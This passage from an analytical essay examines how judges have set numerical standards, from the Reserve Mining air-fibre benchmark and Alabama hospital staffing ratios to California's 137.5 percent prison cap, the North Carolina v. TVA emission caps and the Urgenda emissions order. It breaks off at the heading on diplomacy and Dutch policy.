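Bright needed a numerical limit only for fibres in the air, because moving the tailings would end the dumping in the lake but the plant would go on crushing ore. He ordered Reserve to bring the fibre count below "a medically significant level", which nobody could specify. He then wrote that controls might be adequate if they reduced the count to the level ordinarily found in "a control city such as St. Paul". He acknowledged that this "court-fashioned standard" might be stricter than most of the state's existing rules.

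Taylor's study had used St. Paul to test whether Silver Bay's air was unusual, and Bright turned the comparison into a legal limit. He did not have to know a safe dose, since Reserve only had to stop making Silver Bay's air worse than air elsewhere. The method also tolerates some measurement error. If a laboratory consistently counts double the true number of fibres, it will do so for both cities, and the comparison will still hold. But St. Paul's air was not necessarily safe, and if it became cleaner, Reserve's limit would tighten without any new evidence about health.

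Minnesota's Pollution Control Agency later wrote the benchmark into Reserve's permit, and Reserve challenged it. An expert had testified that St. Paul might have no amphibole fibres (the mineral family that includes amosite), in which case Reserve could never comply. A state trial court then allowed any count that was not "medically significant", which would have made the limit useless because nobody knew which counts were medically significant. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency* (1978), Justice Otis of the state's supreme court restored the agency's version, saying that other cities could serve as the control and that only the federal court could change the standard.

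The trial court had also told the parties to count all silicate fibres, a much wider class than amphibole fibres. Suppose a given volume of air contains 60 amphibole fibres in Silver Bay and 10 in St. Paul, plus 1,000 harmless silicate fibres in each. Silver Bay has six times as many of the dangerous fibres, but only 5 percent more fibres in total. Otis rejected the wider definition because it would distort the comparison in this way. He also upheld the agency's plan to sample the air at each of six sites every 18 days. The agency estimated that Reserve's plan would have produced two samples a year at each site. After settling these details, Otis remarked that "courts are ill-equipped to deal with technical engineering problems" and urged both sides to compromise.

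Reserve spent millions of dollars on equipment to clean the air, according to MPR News' *Company seeks to reopen 1970s Reserve Mining case* (2007). The benchmark worked only with continued monitoring, but the head of the Pollution Control Agency told MPR News in *Concern rises over fibers in Silver Bay air* (2007) that monitoring had lapsed for quite a few years before resuming, and that he was not sure why.

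### Lord's removal and the move to land

The day after the 1975 decision, before it had taken effect, Lord called the parties to a hearing, issued orders, and made suggestions to Minnesota's governor and legislature. The Eighth Circuit declared all of this void, and in *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976) it removed him from the case for bias and for deliberately disregarding its earlier ruling.

Chief Judge Edward Devitt took over the case. After Minnesota and Reserve failed to agree on a disposal site, he ordered in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1976) that the dumping end by July 7, 1977. The state's supreme court then ruled for the site Reserve wanted, about seven miles inland, and the federal deadline became April 15, 1980. Resources' *Last Milepost in the Taconite Case* put the expected cost at $370 million, about 50 percent more than Reserve's offer. Reserve began putting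 its tailings on land in 1980, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*.

### Fear as proof

Bright required plaintiffs to support a frightening theory with evidence. In this case, the fibres resembled a known human carcinogen, measurements showed that people were exposed to them, and an expert whom neither side had chosen shared the concern. Bright rejected claims with weaker support, such as Lord's finding that the air discharge endangered people as far away as Wisconsin, which relied partly on a study of fibres in snow. Bright pointed out that the snow 24 miles from the plant held only 0.5 percent as much of the mineral as the snow in Silver Bay.

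In *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), the Eighth Circuit ruled that the medical concern that had justified a preventive order did not prove that Reserve had violated its state permit. The permit prohibited "material adverse effects" on the water, and the trial court had fined the company on the ground that reasonable medical concern amounted to such an effect. The appeal court upheld the fines only because the tailings had discoloured the lake.

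The objection is stronger on the question of how much risk justifies action. Brown's view that a carcinogen should be removed if possible applies to a single fibre as much as to a billion. Bright's test sets no level below which a risk would be too small to justify spending $370 million. Bright also relied on statutes. He noted that plaintiffs in most common-law nuisance cases over health, which rest on past judicial decisions rather than legislation, must show present harm or at least an immediate threat. A judge without a statute aimed at prevention would have had more trouble reaching his result.

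### Six more years of exposure

The delay is harder to defend. If the plant kept up its usual rate, it put nearly 150 million more tons of tailings into the lake between Lord's order and the 1980 deadline. The Army Corps of Engineers was supposed to provide filtered water in the meantime, but the federal government told the appeal court that only one of six communities was moving to filter its whole supply. The others had filters only in public eating places and a few fire halls, not on home taps. After Lord's removal, the courts ordered temporary filtration until the towns could build permanent plants, as Devitt described in *United States of America, Plaintiff*. Bright considered the air a greater hazard than the water, and people in Silver Bay could not filter it.

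Reserve told the appeal court that construction would take three years or less once the state approved a site, and it took about three years after the state ruling in 1977. The dispute over the site, which Bright had left to Minnesota, took up most of the other two years. Bright could probably have reduced the exposure, at far less cost than closing the plant, by setting a firm date for choosing a site and requiring filters for every household from the start.

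Bright's belief that there was no emergency also rested partly on health data collected too soon to show much. Thomas Mason of the National Cancer Institute had compared Duluth's cancer deaths from 1950 to 1969 with those elsewhere in Minnesota. Only rectal cancer had risen among both men and women in the late 1960s, and he attributed the rise to chance, or at least to something other than Reserve. Barry Levy, an epidemiologist assigned to the state health department, found no excess of gastrointestinal cancer in Duluth between 1969 and 1972. But the plant had opened in 1955 and reached its full discharge only in 1960, so few cancers would have appeared by 1972 even if the fibres were dangerous. In 2007, according to MPR News, the health department was still studying whether taconite fibres can cause mesothelioma, a rare cancer usually associated with asbestos.

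## The cap on California's prison population

American judges have also set numerical standards for state hospitals and prisons, where the danger came from crowding and neglect rather than a pollutant. In the best-known example, a court capped California's prison population at 137.5 percent of the number the prisons were designed to hold. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap five to four in 2011, and the justices argued about whether judges were competent to choose that number.

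### Staffing ratios for Alabama's hospitals

In 1970 patients held against their will at Bryce Hospital in Tuscaloosa sued Alabama. Judge Frank Johnson ruled that they had a constitutional right to treatment and gave the state six months to provide it. When the state failed, he called a hearing. Leading mental health specialists testified. Both sides and outside bodies such as the American Psychological Association proposed standards.

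Johnson (1972), in *Wyatt v. Stickney*, turned the proposals into an order. For every 250 patients, a hospital needed at least 2 psychiatrists, 4 other doctors, 12 registered nurses and 92 aides. It also had to provide 80 square feet of floor for each patient in a shared room and a toilet for every eight patients, and keep the temperature between 68 and 83°F. Johnson needed little psychiatric expertise to write the order, because the parties and the outside bodies had already agreed on a broad range of conditions. He borrowed other figures, such as the National Academy of Sciences' dietary allowances. The hospitals could depart from the staffing ratios only if they convinced him that patients would benefit, and he warned that lack of money was no excuse.

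The order survived an appeal in 1974, but compliance took decades. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the court set up a monitoring office in 1977 and put Alabama's mental health department into receivership, with an outsider running it, in 1980. In 1997 another judge found that the state was still failing many of the standards, including those on unnecessary medication, physical restraint and individual treatment plans. The Clearinghouse's list of failures includes staff supervision but not staff numbers, which suggests that Alabama found it easier to hire enough people than to make them treat patients well. The case closed in December 2003. Disability Justice's *Wyatt v. Stickney* (2026) puts the cost of the litigation at more than $15 million.

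### What Congress required

California's cap grew out of two class actions. *Coleman*, filed in 1990, concerned mental health care in the state's prisons, and *Plata*, filed in 2001, concerned medical care. The courts first tried narrower remedies, appointing a special master in *Coleman* and a receiver in *Plata*. In 2005 a prisoner died needlessly every six or seven days. By October 2006 the prisons held 162,792 people, twice their design capacity, and the special master and the receiver both reported that crowding was obstructing their work.

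Congress had made such caps hard to obtain. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act, only a panel of three judges could order one, and it had to make several findings:

- An earlier, less intrusive order had failed, although the state had had a reasonable time to comply.
- Crowding was the primary cause of the constitutional violation, and no other relief would cure it. The evidence for both had to be "clear and convincing".
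- The cap was narrowly drawn, went no further than necessary, and was the least intrusive way to correct the violation.

The judges also had to give "substantial weight" to any harm to public safety. They needed clear and convincing evidence for the cause of the violation and the lack of alternatives but, as at Trail, not for the number they set.

The panel held fourteen days of trial, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Three Judge District Court Summary* (2009). It found that crowding was the primary cause, largely because the prisons held twice as many people as they and their clinics were designed for. Hiring more doctors would not have been enough, since they would have had nowhere to work. The judges also thought California was too short of money to build the space it needed.

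### Choosing a figure between 130 and 145

Design capacity in California means one prisoner to a cell, single bunks in dormitories, and no beds in spaces such as gymnasiums. In August 2008 the state's 33 adult prisons had a design capacity of 79,828 and held 156,352 people, or 195.9 percent of capacity.

The prisoners' lawyers asked for a cap of 130 percent. According to the three-judge court's *Opinion and Order* (2009), they took the figure from Deborah Hysen, who led the governor's prison construction team and had recommended it as a long-term goal because it was the federal standard. Former heads of the prison systems of Texas, California and Washington State testified that adequate care would be possible at that level, though two warned that some older prisons might need a lower limit.

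The 145 percent figure came from a panel the governor had appointed in 2004. A group of experienced wardens had estimated that the prisons could run safely at that level while still offering education and training. But their estimate left out medical and mental health care. The prisoners' experts said the right figure must therefore be lower, though none calculated how much lower. Another witness testified that Illinois had raised its prison medical care to the constitutional standard at 140 percent. There was also evidence that even 100 percent was too crowded. The state proposed no figure.

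The judges called the evidence for 130 percent strong. They could not tell, however, whether the federal standard reflected the constitutional minimum or simply good policy. They concluded that the limit should be somewhere between 130 and 145 percent and "out of caution" took the midpoint. Multiplying 79,828 by 1.375 gives 109,763 prisoners, so the state had to remove 46,589, which the court rounded to 46,000. The alternatives would have had these effects:

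| Cap | Prisoners allowed | Reduction from 156,352 |
|---|---|---|
| 130% | 103,776 | 52,576 |
| 137.5% | 109,763 | 46,589 |
| 145% | 115,750 | 40,602 |

Each percentage point represented about 800 prisoners, so setting the cap at the midpoint rather than at 130 percent let the state hold nearly 6,000 more people.

The midpoint between 130 and 145 was more a legal compromise than an estimate. Choosing the midpoint minimises the largest possible error when nothing indicates where in a range the right answer lies, but the judges had evidence pointing to the lower half. Several witnesses had testified directly in favour of 130, and the judges knew that 145 was too high because the wardens had been answering a different question. They moved up from 130 because the Act required them to disturb the state as little as possible. The proposed numbers may also have influenced them more than they realised,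 as experiments on anchoring in judges suggest.

The judges treated 137.5 percent as provisional. If care was still inadequate at that level, the prisoners could ask for a lower cap. The judges also let the state decide how to reach the target and did not require it to release any prisoner immediately.

### Predicting the effect on crime

The trial spent nearly ten days on public safety. The most useful evidence was a 2007 report by experts whom California's own corrections department convened. They estimated that the state would cut its prison population by 38,500 to 43,500 if it kept people who broke a parole condition out of prison, reformed parole more generally, and gave prisoners more time off for good behaviour. They estimated that rehabilitation programmes would cut it by another 2,194 to 4,388. The total is between 40,694 and 47,888, so only the upper end of the range would have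 met the cap.

The judges concluded that the state could reach the target without meaningful harm to public safety. The prisoners' own experts had acknowledged studies in which a 10 percent rise in imprisonment cut crime by 2 to 4 percent. The cap required a cut of about 30 percent in the prison population. If reducing imprisonment raised crime in the same proportion, crime would rise by 6 to 12 percent. The court did not make this calculation, but it gave two reasons to doubt such a result: researchers disputed the studies, and other states had reduced their prison populations without an increase in crime by focusing the reductions on low-risk people.

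Those are good reasons to expect a smaller effect, but they hardly justify confidence that there would be none. One of the state's experts said that the reduction might harm public safety, improve it or make no difference. The judges dismissed this as "equivocal", although it was probably a fair summary of what anyone knew. Their reasoning was stronger when they added that they would have ordered the cap even if it slightly harmed public safety, because the injuries to prisoners were so serious. The Act had given them the authority to make that judgment about acceptable risk.

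### Kennedy's defence and the two dissents

In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority, read the Act to require a cap at the highest population at which the remedy would still work. He accepted that there were "no scientific tools available to determine the precise population reduction" and said the lower court had been as precise as the record allowed. Because he was reviewing the figure only for clear error, he did not have to agree that 137.5 percent was the best number.

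Kennedy also relied on the state's silence about the number. The prisoners had tried to justify 130 percent, but California, which knew the most about the prisons, had not tried to show that any other number would work. The Ducktown company's silence had counted against it in the same way. Perhaps California feared that naming a figure would weaken its argument against having any cap.

The state complained that the experts had merely repeated a professional standard. Kennedy replied that they had testified to what would cure the violation, and that the federal standard only made their view more credible. His argument supports a cap near 130 percent, but given his own reading of the Act and the evidence from Illinois, it offers weaker support for choosing 137.5 percent over 140.

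Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the judges were "utterly unqualified" to find that adequate care was possible at 137.5 percent. He wrote that they had heard two numbers and "decided to split the difference", and that averaging experts' figures does not make a judge competent. He cited Horowitz's work on court-ordered reform and objected to structural injunctions in general. Traditional injunctions usually demanded a single act, but a judge who manages an institution must predict how people will behave, and Scalia thought such predictions depended on the judge's politics. Judges with other views would have "found" that releasing prisoners increases crime, and because the law treats these predictions as findings of fact, an appeal court had little power to overturn them.

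He is probably right that other judges would have made different findings. But whether releasing a particular group of prisoners raises crime is still a factual question, even if nobody can answer it well. The policy choice is how much crime to risk to prevent a given number of deaths.

Scalia would have let courts release a prisoner only if that person was being denied treatment and could not get it without being released. This would have avoided the need for a cap but done little about a failure spread across 33 prisons. He also accepted that a court could order a whole prison to raise the temperature if its cells were unconstitutionally cold. To enforce that order, a judge would need a figure such as Johnson's 68 degrees.

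Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, objected more to the evidence. The three judges had refused to hear the state's latest evidence on prison conditions, and Alito thought care was improving. Reviewers had classed 18 deaths as likely preventable in 2006 and only 3 in 2007. Kennedy also included deaths that were "possibly preventable", and his total rose from 66 to 68. Alito also doubted that the state had to remove 46,000 prisoners before it could disinfect examination tables or hire better doctors. The special master in *Coleman* had said that even releasing 100,000 people would leave the mental health problem "largely unmitigated" without other measures.

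On public safety, Alito pointed to Philadelphia, where federal courts had capped the jail population in the early 1990s. Over 18 months, the police rearrested thousands of released prisoners for 9,732 new crimes, and the charges included 79 murders. Kennedy replied that the Philadelphia order differed because it had barred the city from admitting most new prisoners. He added that the prisoners' lawyer there disputed the claim about murders. The count also does not show how many of the crimes would have happened without the cap.

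Alito's most persuasive argument was that an appeal court should defer less to a trial judge's choice between experts on a broad empirical question, such as whether imprisonment prevents crime, than to ordinary findings of fact. Watching a witness testify helps a trial judge decide whether that person is lying, but it gives the judge no advantage in reading a study of crime rates, which the appeal judges can read too.

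### Extensions and compliance

California helped to set the timetable, much as Chayes would have expected. The three-judge court's *Order to Reduce Prison Population* (2010) took its limits from the state's revised plan: 167 percent after six months, then 155, 147 and, after two years, 137.5 percent. The appeal delayed the start, so the final deadline became June 2013.

In 2011 the state began "realignment", which sent people convicted of certain felonies, and many who had broken parole, to county jails instead of state prisons. The prisons held 144,188 people when it began, according to *Defendants' January 2012 Status Report in Response to June 30, 2011 Order* (2012). This was not enough to meet the deadline. In June 2013 the judges ordered a further cut of about 9,600 prisoners, and that December they extended the deadline to April 2014, as California Healthline's *Calif. Granted Two Additional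 Years To Meet Prison Population Cap* recounts. In February 2014 they extended it again, to February 28, 2016, with interim limits of 143 and 141.5 percent. If the state missed one of these targets, a court-appointed compliance officer would order releases, according to Correctional News' *Court Gives California Two Years to Lower Prison Population* (2014).

Voters then helped reduce the prison population by passing Proposition 47 in November 2014, which lowered some drug possession charges from felonies to misdemeanours. The head of the corrections department called it integral to meeting the cap, and HuffPost's *Landmark California Law Has Released Nearly 3,000 Inmates* reported 2,923 releases under it by early 2015. The population first fell below the cap on January 29, 2015. *California eases prison crowding after years of trying* (Bernstein, 2015) gave the count as 113,463, about 300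 below the limit.

The limit was by then 113,722, almost 4,000 higher than the 109,763 that the judges had calculated in 2009, because design capacity had grown by about 2,900 while the percentage stayed the same. A cap expressed as a ratio lets the state comply by adding beds as well as by removing people. The state could also comply by moving people to places the cap did not cover. The California State Auditor (2015) found that many counties still had overcrowded jails because of realignment. This was partly the empty compliance that Horowitz had described, but the state's prisons did hold about 43,000 fewer people than in 2008.

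### Care, crime and continued supervision

The court remained involved after the state met the cap. CDCR's *Three‑Judge Court Quarterly Update* (2024), from the state's corrections department, was one of a series of compliance reports that had continued for nine years. Supervising prisons by counting prisoners takes far less work than judging whether they receive adequate care. The receiver was still in charge of medical care when the Auditor reported in April 2015.

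A lawyer for the prisoners said that year, in ESCR-Net's *Brown v. Plata*, that less crowding had made it easier to provide health care. That is plausible, but the cap did not cause every improvement. Preventable and possibly preventable deaths had already fallen from 66 in 2008 to 46 in 2009, before the first step of the timetable took effect. The receiver had said that people who expected a smaller population to solve the health care problem were "simply wrong", although he thought crowding would make any solution slower and more expensive.

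Alito ended his dissent by saying that he feared "a grim roster of victims" and that a few years would show whether he was right. California's crime rate alone cannot show whether he was, because crime changes for many reasons and the state changed its sentencing, parole rules and use of jails within about four years. A fair test would have to compare counties, or groups of offenders, that these changes affected to different degrees. The 2009 order required California to estimate how far its prison population would fall, but it did not provide for a study of crime like the Trail tribunal's study of smoke.

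## Power plant limits struck down on appeal: North Carolina v. TVA

In January 2009, a federal judge in North Carolina used public nuisance law to set emission limits for four coal-fired power plants, although Congress had given the job of setting air pollution limits to the EPA and the states. California's three judges, by contrast, had a statute that specified when they could impose a cap. An appeals court struck down the power plant limits eighteen months later, and in 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a similar attempt to limit carbon dioxide.

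### Twelve days of evidence

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, ran 11 coal plants in Tennessee, Alabama and Kentucky. In 2002 North Carolina passed the Clean Smokestacks Act, which capped emissions from its own power plants and told officials to seek comparable cuts from TVA, by litigation if necessary. The state sued over all 11 plants in 2006. Judge Lacy Thornburg heard the case without a jury in July 2008 and gave his findings in *State of North Carolina v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2009).

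Most of the harm came from pollutants that form after the smoke leaves the chimney. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air to form fine particles, and nitrogen oxides also help form ozone. Experts therefore had to model weather and chemistry to estimate how much of North Carolina's pollution came from each plant.

In 2002 the four plants within 100 miles of the state added 0.4 to 0.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre to the annual average in many western counties. The state's averages ran from 12.6 to 15.2, so the plants accounted for about 3 or 4 percent. They also added 4 to 8 parts per billion to peak ozone in much of western North Carolina, against a national standard of 75. Both sides' data showed that the other seven plants contributed much less. The two in Kentucky, for example, together added less than 0.1 micrograms in any county. Thornburg found a nuisance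 at the four near plants only. The gap between the two groups was wide enough that he didn't have to say how large a contribution had to be before it became unreasonable, and he never did.

North Carolina estimated that the controls it wanted would save 98 lives a year in the state. Thornburg called this figure "fraught with uncertainty", because leading experts disagreed about how much a small reduction in fine particles lowers deaths. He found only that the particles raise the risk of early death, even in air that meets the national standard. He relied heavily on a 2006 report, which he thought was objective because the EPA had commissioned it for unrelated reasons. He summarised it badly, writing that breathing the particles is "90-100% certain to cause premature mortality in humans". He presumably meant that experts were 90 to 100 percent confident that the particles cause some early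 deaths, not that nearly everyone who breathes them will die early.

TVA's epidemiologist doubted that particles at such low levels cause heart and lung disease. To argue that the science was unsettled, he cited a study in which nitrogen dioxide appeared to protect health. Thornburg called that conclusion absurd, although the witness had not endorsed it. Thornburg's better reason for rejecting the testimony was that the vast majority of studies contradicted it.

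Thornburg gave no such reason when the experts disagreed about construction times. North Carolina's expert said that TVA could add a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide, in 27 months on average, and a catalytic unit, which removes nitrogen oxides, in 21. TVA's expert said they would take five years and three years, respectively. Thornburg simply found the state's expert "more credible". When TVA asked for more time at its John Sevier plant, he refused and repeated that finding, according to his August 2009 order in the case. Alito's objection in the California case applies here too, because watching an engineer testify is a poor way to learn how long a scrubber takes to build.

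### Caps from another state's statute

Thornburg's judgment, printed in *North Carolina Ex Rel. Cooper v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, required scrubbers and catalytic units for all 22 generating units at the four plants, with the last deadline at the end of 2013. He adopted estimates that put the remaining work at about $1 billion, more than a third of it for scrubbers that TVA was already building. North Carolina's experts had estimated a cost of $3 billion for all 11 plants, while TVA's experts had estimated $5 billion.

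The judgment also capped each unit's yearly emissions. James Staudt, North Carolina's main expert witness, produced these numbers by working out what the Clean Smokestacks Act would require if it applied to TVA, then calculating what each unit would emit with the right equipment. For instance, the cap of 1,023 tons of sulphur dioxide for one John Sevier unit corresponds to emitting 0.15 pounds per million BTU of heat and burning about 13.6 trillion BTU of coal a year.

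So the caps reflect what a well-equipped plant emits, not how much pollution people can safely breathe. A judge can get such a number from engineers without settling the dispute over deaths, but it cannot show whether removing the last few tons of pollution is worth the cost.

Thornburg accepted that a single cap on TVA's whole system would reduce more pollution, and more efficiently, but he could not order one because nuisance law required proof that each plant was harming North Carolina.

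### Why the Fourth Circuit reversed

In July 2010 three judges of the Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, unanimously threw out the order. Judge Harvie Wilkinson's opinion in *State of North Carolina v. TVA* (2010) gave two fairly narrow grounds and a much broader one.

The Supreme Court held in *International Paper Co. v. Ouellette* (1987) that courts must judge pollution that crosses a state line by the law of the state it comes from. Thornburg had cited the nuisance law of Alabama and Tennessee, but his caps matched Staudt's table line by line, and Staudt had built the table from North Carolina's statute. Wilkinson concluded that Thornburg had in effect imposed North Carolina's law on its neighbours. Thornburg had to take his figures from some other source, but North Carolina's statute was a bad choice because the state's legislature had no power over the plants.

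The plants also had state permits, and Wilkinson assumed that TVA was complying with them. He held that in both Alabama and Tennessee, an activity the state expressly permits can be a nuisance only if it is carried out negligently. North Carolina had not alleged negligence.

Wilkinson's broader ground was the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA sets national air standards and states write plans and issue permits to meet them. A state harmed by a neighbour's pollution can petition the EPA. Wilkinson saw a strong presumption against nuisance suits that seek different emission standards, though he did not hold that the Act bars every nuisance suit. Without that presumption, a plant might face one limit in its permit and different limits from judges in different states. He warned that this could increase pollution, because companies might run their plants harder wherever courts were lenient.

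A plant with three different caps can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest, so the conflict is less severe than Wilkinson suggested. The more serious problem is that the judge who set the strictest cap would be setting energy policy for every state that buys the plant's power.

Wilkinson also doubted that Congress thought a judge in a twelve-day trial could evaluate "more than a mere fraction of the information" available to regulatory agencies. These agencies employ specialists in chemistry, medicine and meteorology, take comments from industry and environmental groups, and apply one rule to a whole industry.

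### Expertise and legal authority

The appeals court reversed Thornburg's order on grounds of legal authority, and Wilkinson's opinion left his findings about particles, illness and engineering in place. Wilkinson conceded that people could argue about whether expert witnesses can match the EPA's resources, then wrote that "Congress evidently thought not". That turns a claim about judges' competence into one about what Congress had chosen. Even if Thornburg had been an atmospheric chemist and had heard evidence for a year, his order would still have failed because of *Ouellette* and the permits.

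The argument that judges lack the authority to set limits is most persuasive on the question of acceptable risk. Thornburg noted that the EPA does not claim to set its standards low enough to prevent all harm. He and the agency therefore disagreed less about the science than about how much harm to tolerate, and Congress had given that decision to the agency.

The argument from expertise was weaker as a prediction about results. North Carolina had petitioned the EPA before it sued. The agency denied the petition in 2006 because it expected a new rule on interstate pollution to solve the problem, but the D.C. Circuit found that rule unlawful in 2008. The petition was pending again when Wilkinson wrote that nothing suggested the process would fail. The EPA was the expert alternative to Thornburg's order, but it had not yet delivered the cuts.

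### What TVA agreed to in 2011

The cuts eventually came from a different dispute. In 1999 the EPA accused TVA of modifying units at nine plants without the required permits, and in 2004 North Carolina gave notice that it would sue over the same violations, according to the *TVA Consent Decree* (2011). TVA settled with the EPA, several states and citizen groups in April 2011. North Carolina then withdrew its request for Supreme Court review of Wilkinson's ruling, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket. EPA's *Tennessee Valley Authority Clean Air Act Settlement* (2011) sets out the terms, and Facing South's *Landmark TVA pollution settlement will help the South breathe easier* (2011) lists the units TVA agreed to close.

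| | Thornburg's order, 2009 | Settlement, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 4 | 11 |
| Type of cap | Tons a year for each unit | Falling yearly caps for the whole system |
| Last deadline for controls or closures | End of 2013 | 2018 |
| John Sevier (4 units) | Controls on all 4 | 2 units close |
| Widows Creek (8 units) | New controls on 6, continued use on 2 | 6 units close |
| Estimated cost | About $1 billion | $3 billion to $5 billion |

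North Carolina lost its case but got a broader clean-up than it had won at trial. The clean-up was system-wide, which Thornburg had preferred but could not order. The closures support Wilkinson's warning that court deadlines can lead to spending on the wrong plants. Thornburg had ordered about $336 million of new equipment for six old units at Widows Creek, and two years later TVA chose to close six units there. However, his deadlines were earlier than the settlement's. It is hard to say how much the nuisance suit contributed to the settlement, because the EPA had been pursuing its own case for over a decade.

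The EPA estimated that the settlement would prevent 1,200 to 3,000 early deaths a year. Its specialists published a range because they could not remove the uncertainty that had led Thornburg to reject a precise figure.

### Displacement and carbon dioxide

TVA was also a defendant in *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut* (2011). Eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued TVA and four private power companies in 2004. Together the five companies emitted 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about a tenth of the U.S. total from human activities. The plaintiffs wanted a judge to cap each company's emissions and then lower the cap by a fixed percentage every year for at least a decade.

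They relied on federal common law, which federal judges make themselves in a few areas of national concern. Georgia's suit against the Ducktown smelters is an early example. A federal statute displaces, or replaces, this judge-made law when it "speaks directly" to the same question. Courts require clearer evidence of Congress's purpose before finding that a statute preempts, or overrides, state law. The standards differ because national policy is primarily Congress's job, so federal judges have less reason to defend their own rules.

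The Supreme Court had held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA could therefore limit carbon dioxide from power plants, so all eight justices who took part agreed that the Act had displaced the federal nuisance claim. The EPA had not yet set any such limit, but Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that Congress's delegation of this power displaces federal common law even if the agency decides not to regulate. Anyone who objects to that decision can ask a court to review it under the same "arbitrary" or "capricious" test that the leaded gasoline rule had passed.

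Ginsburg added that an agency was "surely better equipped" for the job. She wrote that judges may not commission scientific studies, convene groups of experts for advice, or invite comments from anyone interested. They can consider only the evidence the parties present, and one trial judge's decision does not bind another.

Part of this is overstated, since the Supreme Court had itself sent a chemist to study the Ducktown smelter, and Judge Lord had appointed experts to supervise studies in the Lake Superior case. But each of those cases concerned one plant and the places around it. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the carbon dioxide case estimated that similar suits could follow against "thousands or hundreds or tens" of other large emitters. A sensible limit for each emitter would depend on the limits for the rest, which is Fuller's polycentric problem on a very large scale, and no trial judge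 could hear from all of them. As in Wilkinson's opinion, though, these points only reinforced a result the statute had already settled.

### Boulder's suit and the endangerment finding

Ginsburg left open whether plaintiffs could sue under state law. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought such a suit in 2018 (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). They accuse Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy of deceptive marketing and want money for the costs of climate change. The Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on October 5, 2026, and its ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

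ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reports that the companies' lawyer argued that large damages awards would let local juries make national energy policy. Boulder's lawyer replied that recovering costs is not regulation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedent" against the suit, while Justice Elena Kagan compared it to the litigation over tobacco and opioids. Alito has recused himself, and a four-four tie would let the case continue in Colorado. Even a clear win for Boulder would not revive court-ordered emission caps, because a jury can award damages without deciding how many tons a company may emit.

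In 2026 the EPA also rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had triggered its rules for vehicle emissions. Under Ginsburg's reasoning, this alone does not revive federal nuisance suits, because Congress's delegation to the EPA remains in place even if the agency refuses to regulate. That reasoning would no longer apply if courts decided that the Clean Air Act never covered greenhouse gases, because there would then be no delegation to displace the suits. Alito and Thomas left this possibility open in 2011 by accepting displacement only on the assumption that *Massachusetts v. EPA* was correct. Camacho and Glicksman (2026) argue in *The Polluter-Pays Principle and Its Enemies* that the Act preserves state claims like Boulder's and that courts owe no deference to the EPA's theory of "preemption-by-inaction".

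### When no agency has the job

Ginsburg called it an "academic question" whether the states could have sued over carbon dioxide if there had been no Clean Air Act. The question becomes practical when no statute covers a hazard. Most of the reasons North Carolina lost would then not apply, because there would be no statute to displace the common law and no permit for a judge to contradict. The argument about expertise would remain, but until a legislature acted, the alternative to a judge's limit would be no limit at all. A judge's lack of training would then be a better reason to appoint experts than to dismiss the case.

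Plaintiffs would still need a law to sue under. Ginsburg stressed that the Supreme Court lacks "creative power akin to that vested in Congress" and had never let states sue over every kind of pollution from outside their borders. State nuisance law may be easier to use, but it requires proof of causation and unreasonable harm, which North Carolina could not provide for seven of TVA's 11 plants.

The hardest cases will involve statutes that cover only part of a problem. Ginsburg emphasised that the Clean Air Act offered "the same relief the plaintiffs seek", because they could petition the EPA for a limit and challenge a refusal in court. A law that only lets an agency collect reports or publish guidance does not give plaintiffs those options, so it probably would not displace a claim for an injunction. Defendants would cite another line she quoted, which says that what matters is whether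 Congress has occupied the field, "not whether it has been occupied in a particular manner".

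## The Dutch 25 percent emissions order: Urgenda

In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court told states that wanted a cap on carbon dioxide to go to the EPA. Four years later, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Two higher courts upheld the order. The judges took the figure from a United Nations climate panel rather than calculating it themselves, and the Dutch government had used it in its own policy for years. It was a borrowed number, meaning one that a court takes from a scientific body, a statute or a party's own commitments.

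The plaintiff, a Dutch foundation called Urgenda, asked for a 40 percent cut in emissions or, failing that, at least 25 percent.

### How the IPCC arrived at 25 to 40 percent

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does no research of its own. It assesses published studies for its 195 member governments. One table in its fourth report, from 2007, showed how far developed countries as a group would have to cut emissions below 1990 levels to hold greenhouse gases at each of three concentrations. The Hague District Court (2015) reproduced the table, which included these ranges:

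| Concentration | Cut by 2020 | Cut by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 25 to 40% | 80 to 95% |
| 550 ppm | 10 to 30% | 40 to 90% |
| 650 ppm | 0 to 25% | 30 to 80% |

The concentrations are in parts per million (ppm), with other greenhouse gases converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The first row mattered because governments wanted to keep warming below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and on the 2007 estimates 450 ppm gave about an even chance of that. Few researchers had looked at such low levels. Of the 177 scenarios in another table in the report, only six ended up between 445 and 490 ppm.

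Climate models can estimate how much the whole world may emit, but dividing that amount between rich and poor countries is a question of fairness. The studies behind the table used several rules to divide it. Under one, emissions per person converge on the same level everywhere. Under another, countries take on stricter duties as they develop. The IPCC left out the extreme cases in which either rich or poor countries made all the cuts, and it noted that its ranges "do not imply political feasibility". The spread from 25 to 40 percent therefore partly reflects disagreement about how much each country should do. Using the range also means accepting the judgment that an even chance of exceeding 2°C is a tolerable risk.

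### The range in diplomacy and Dutch policy

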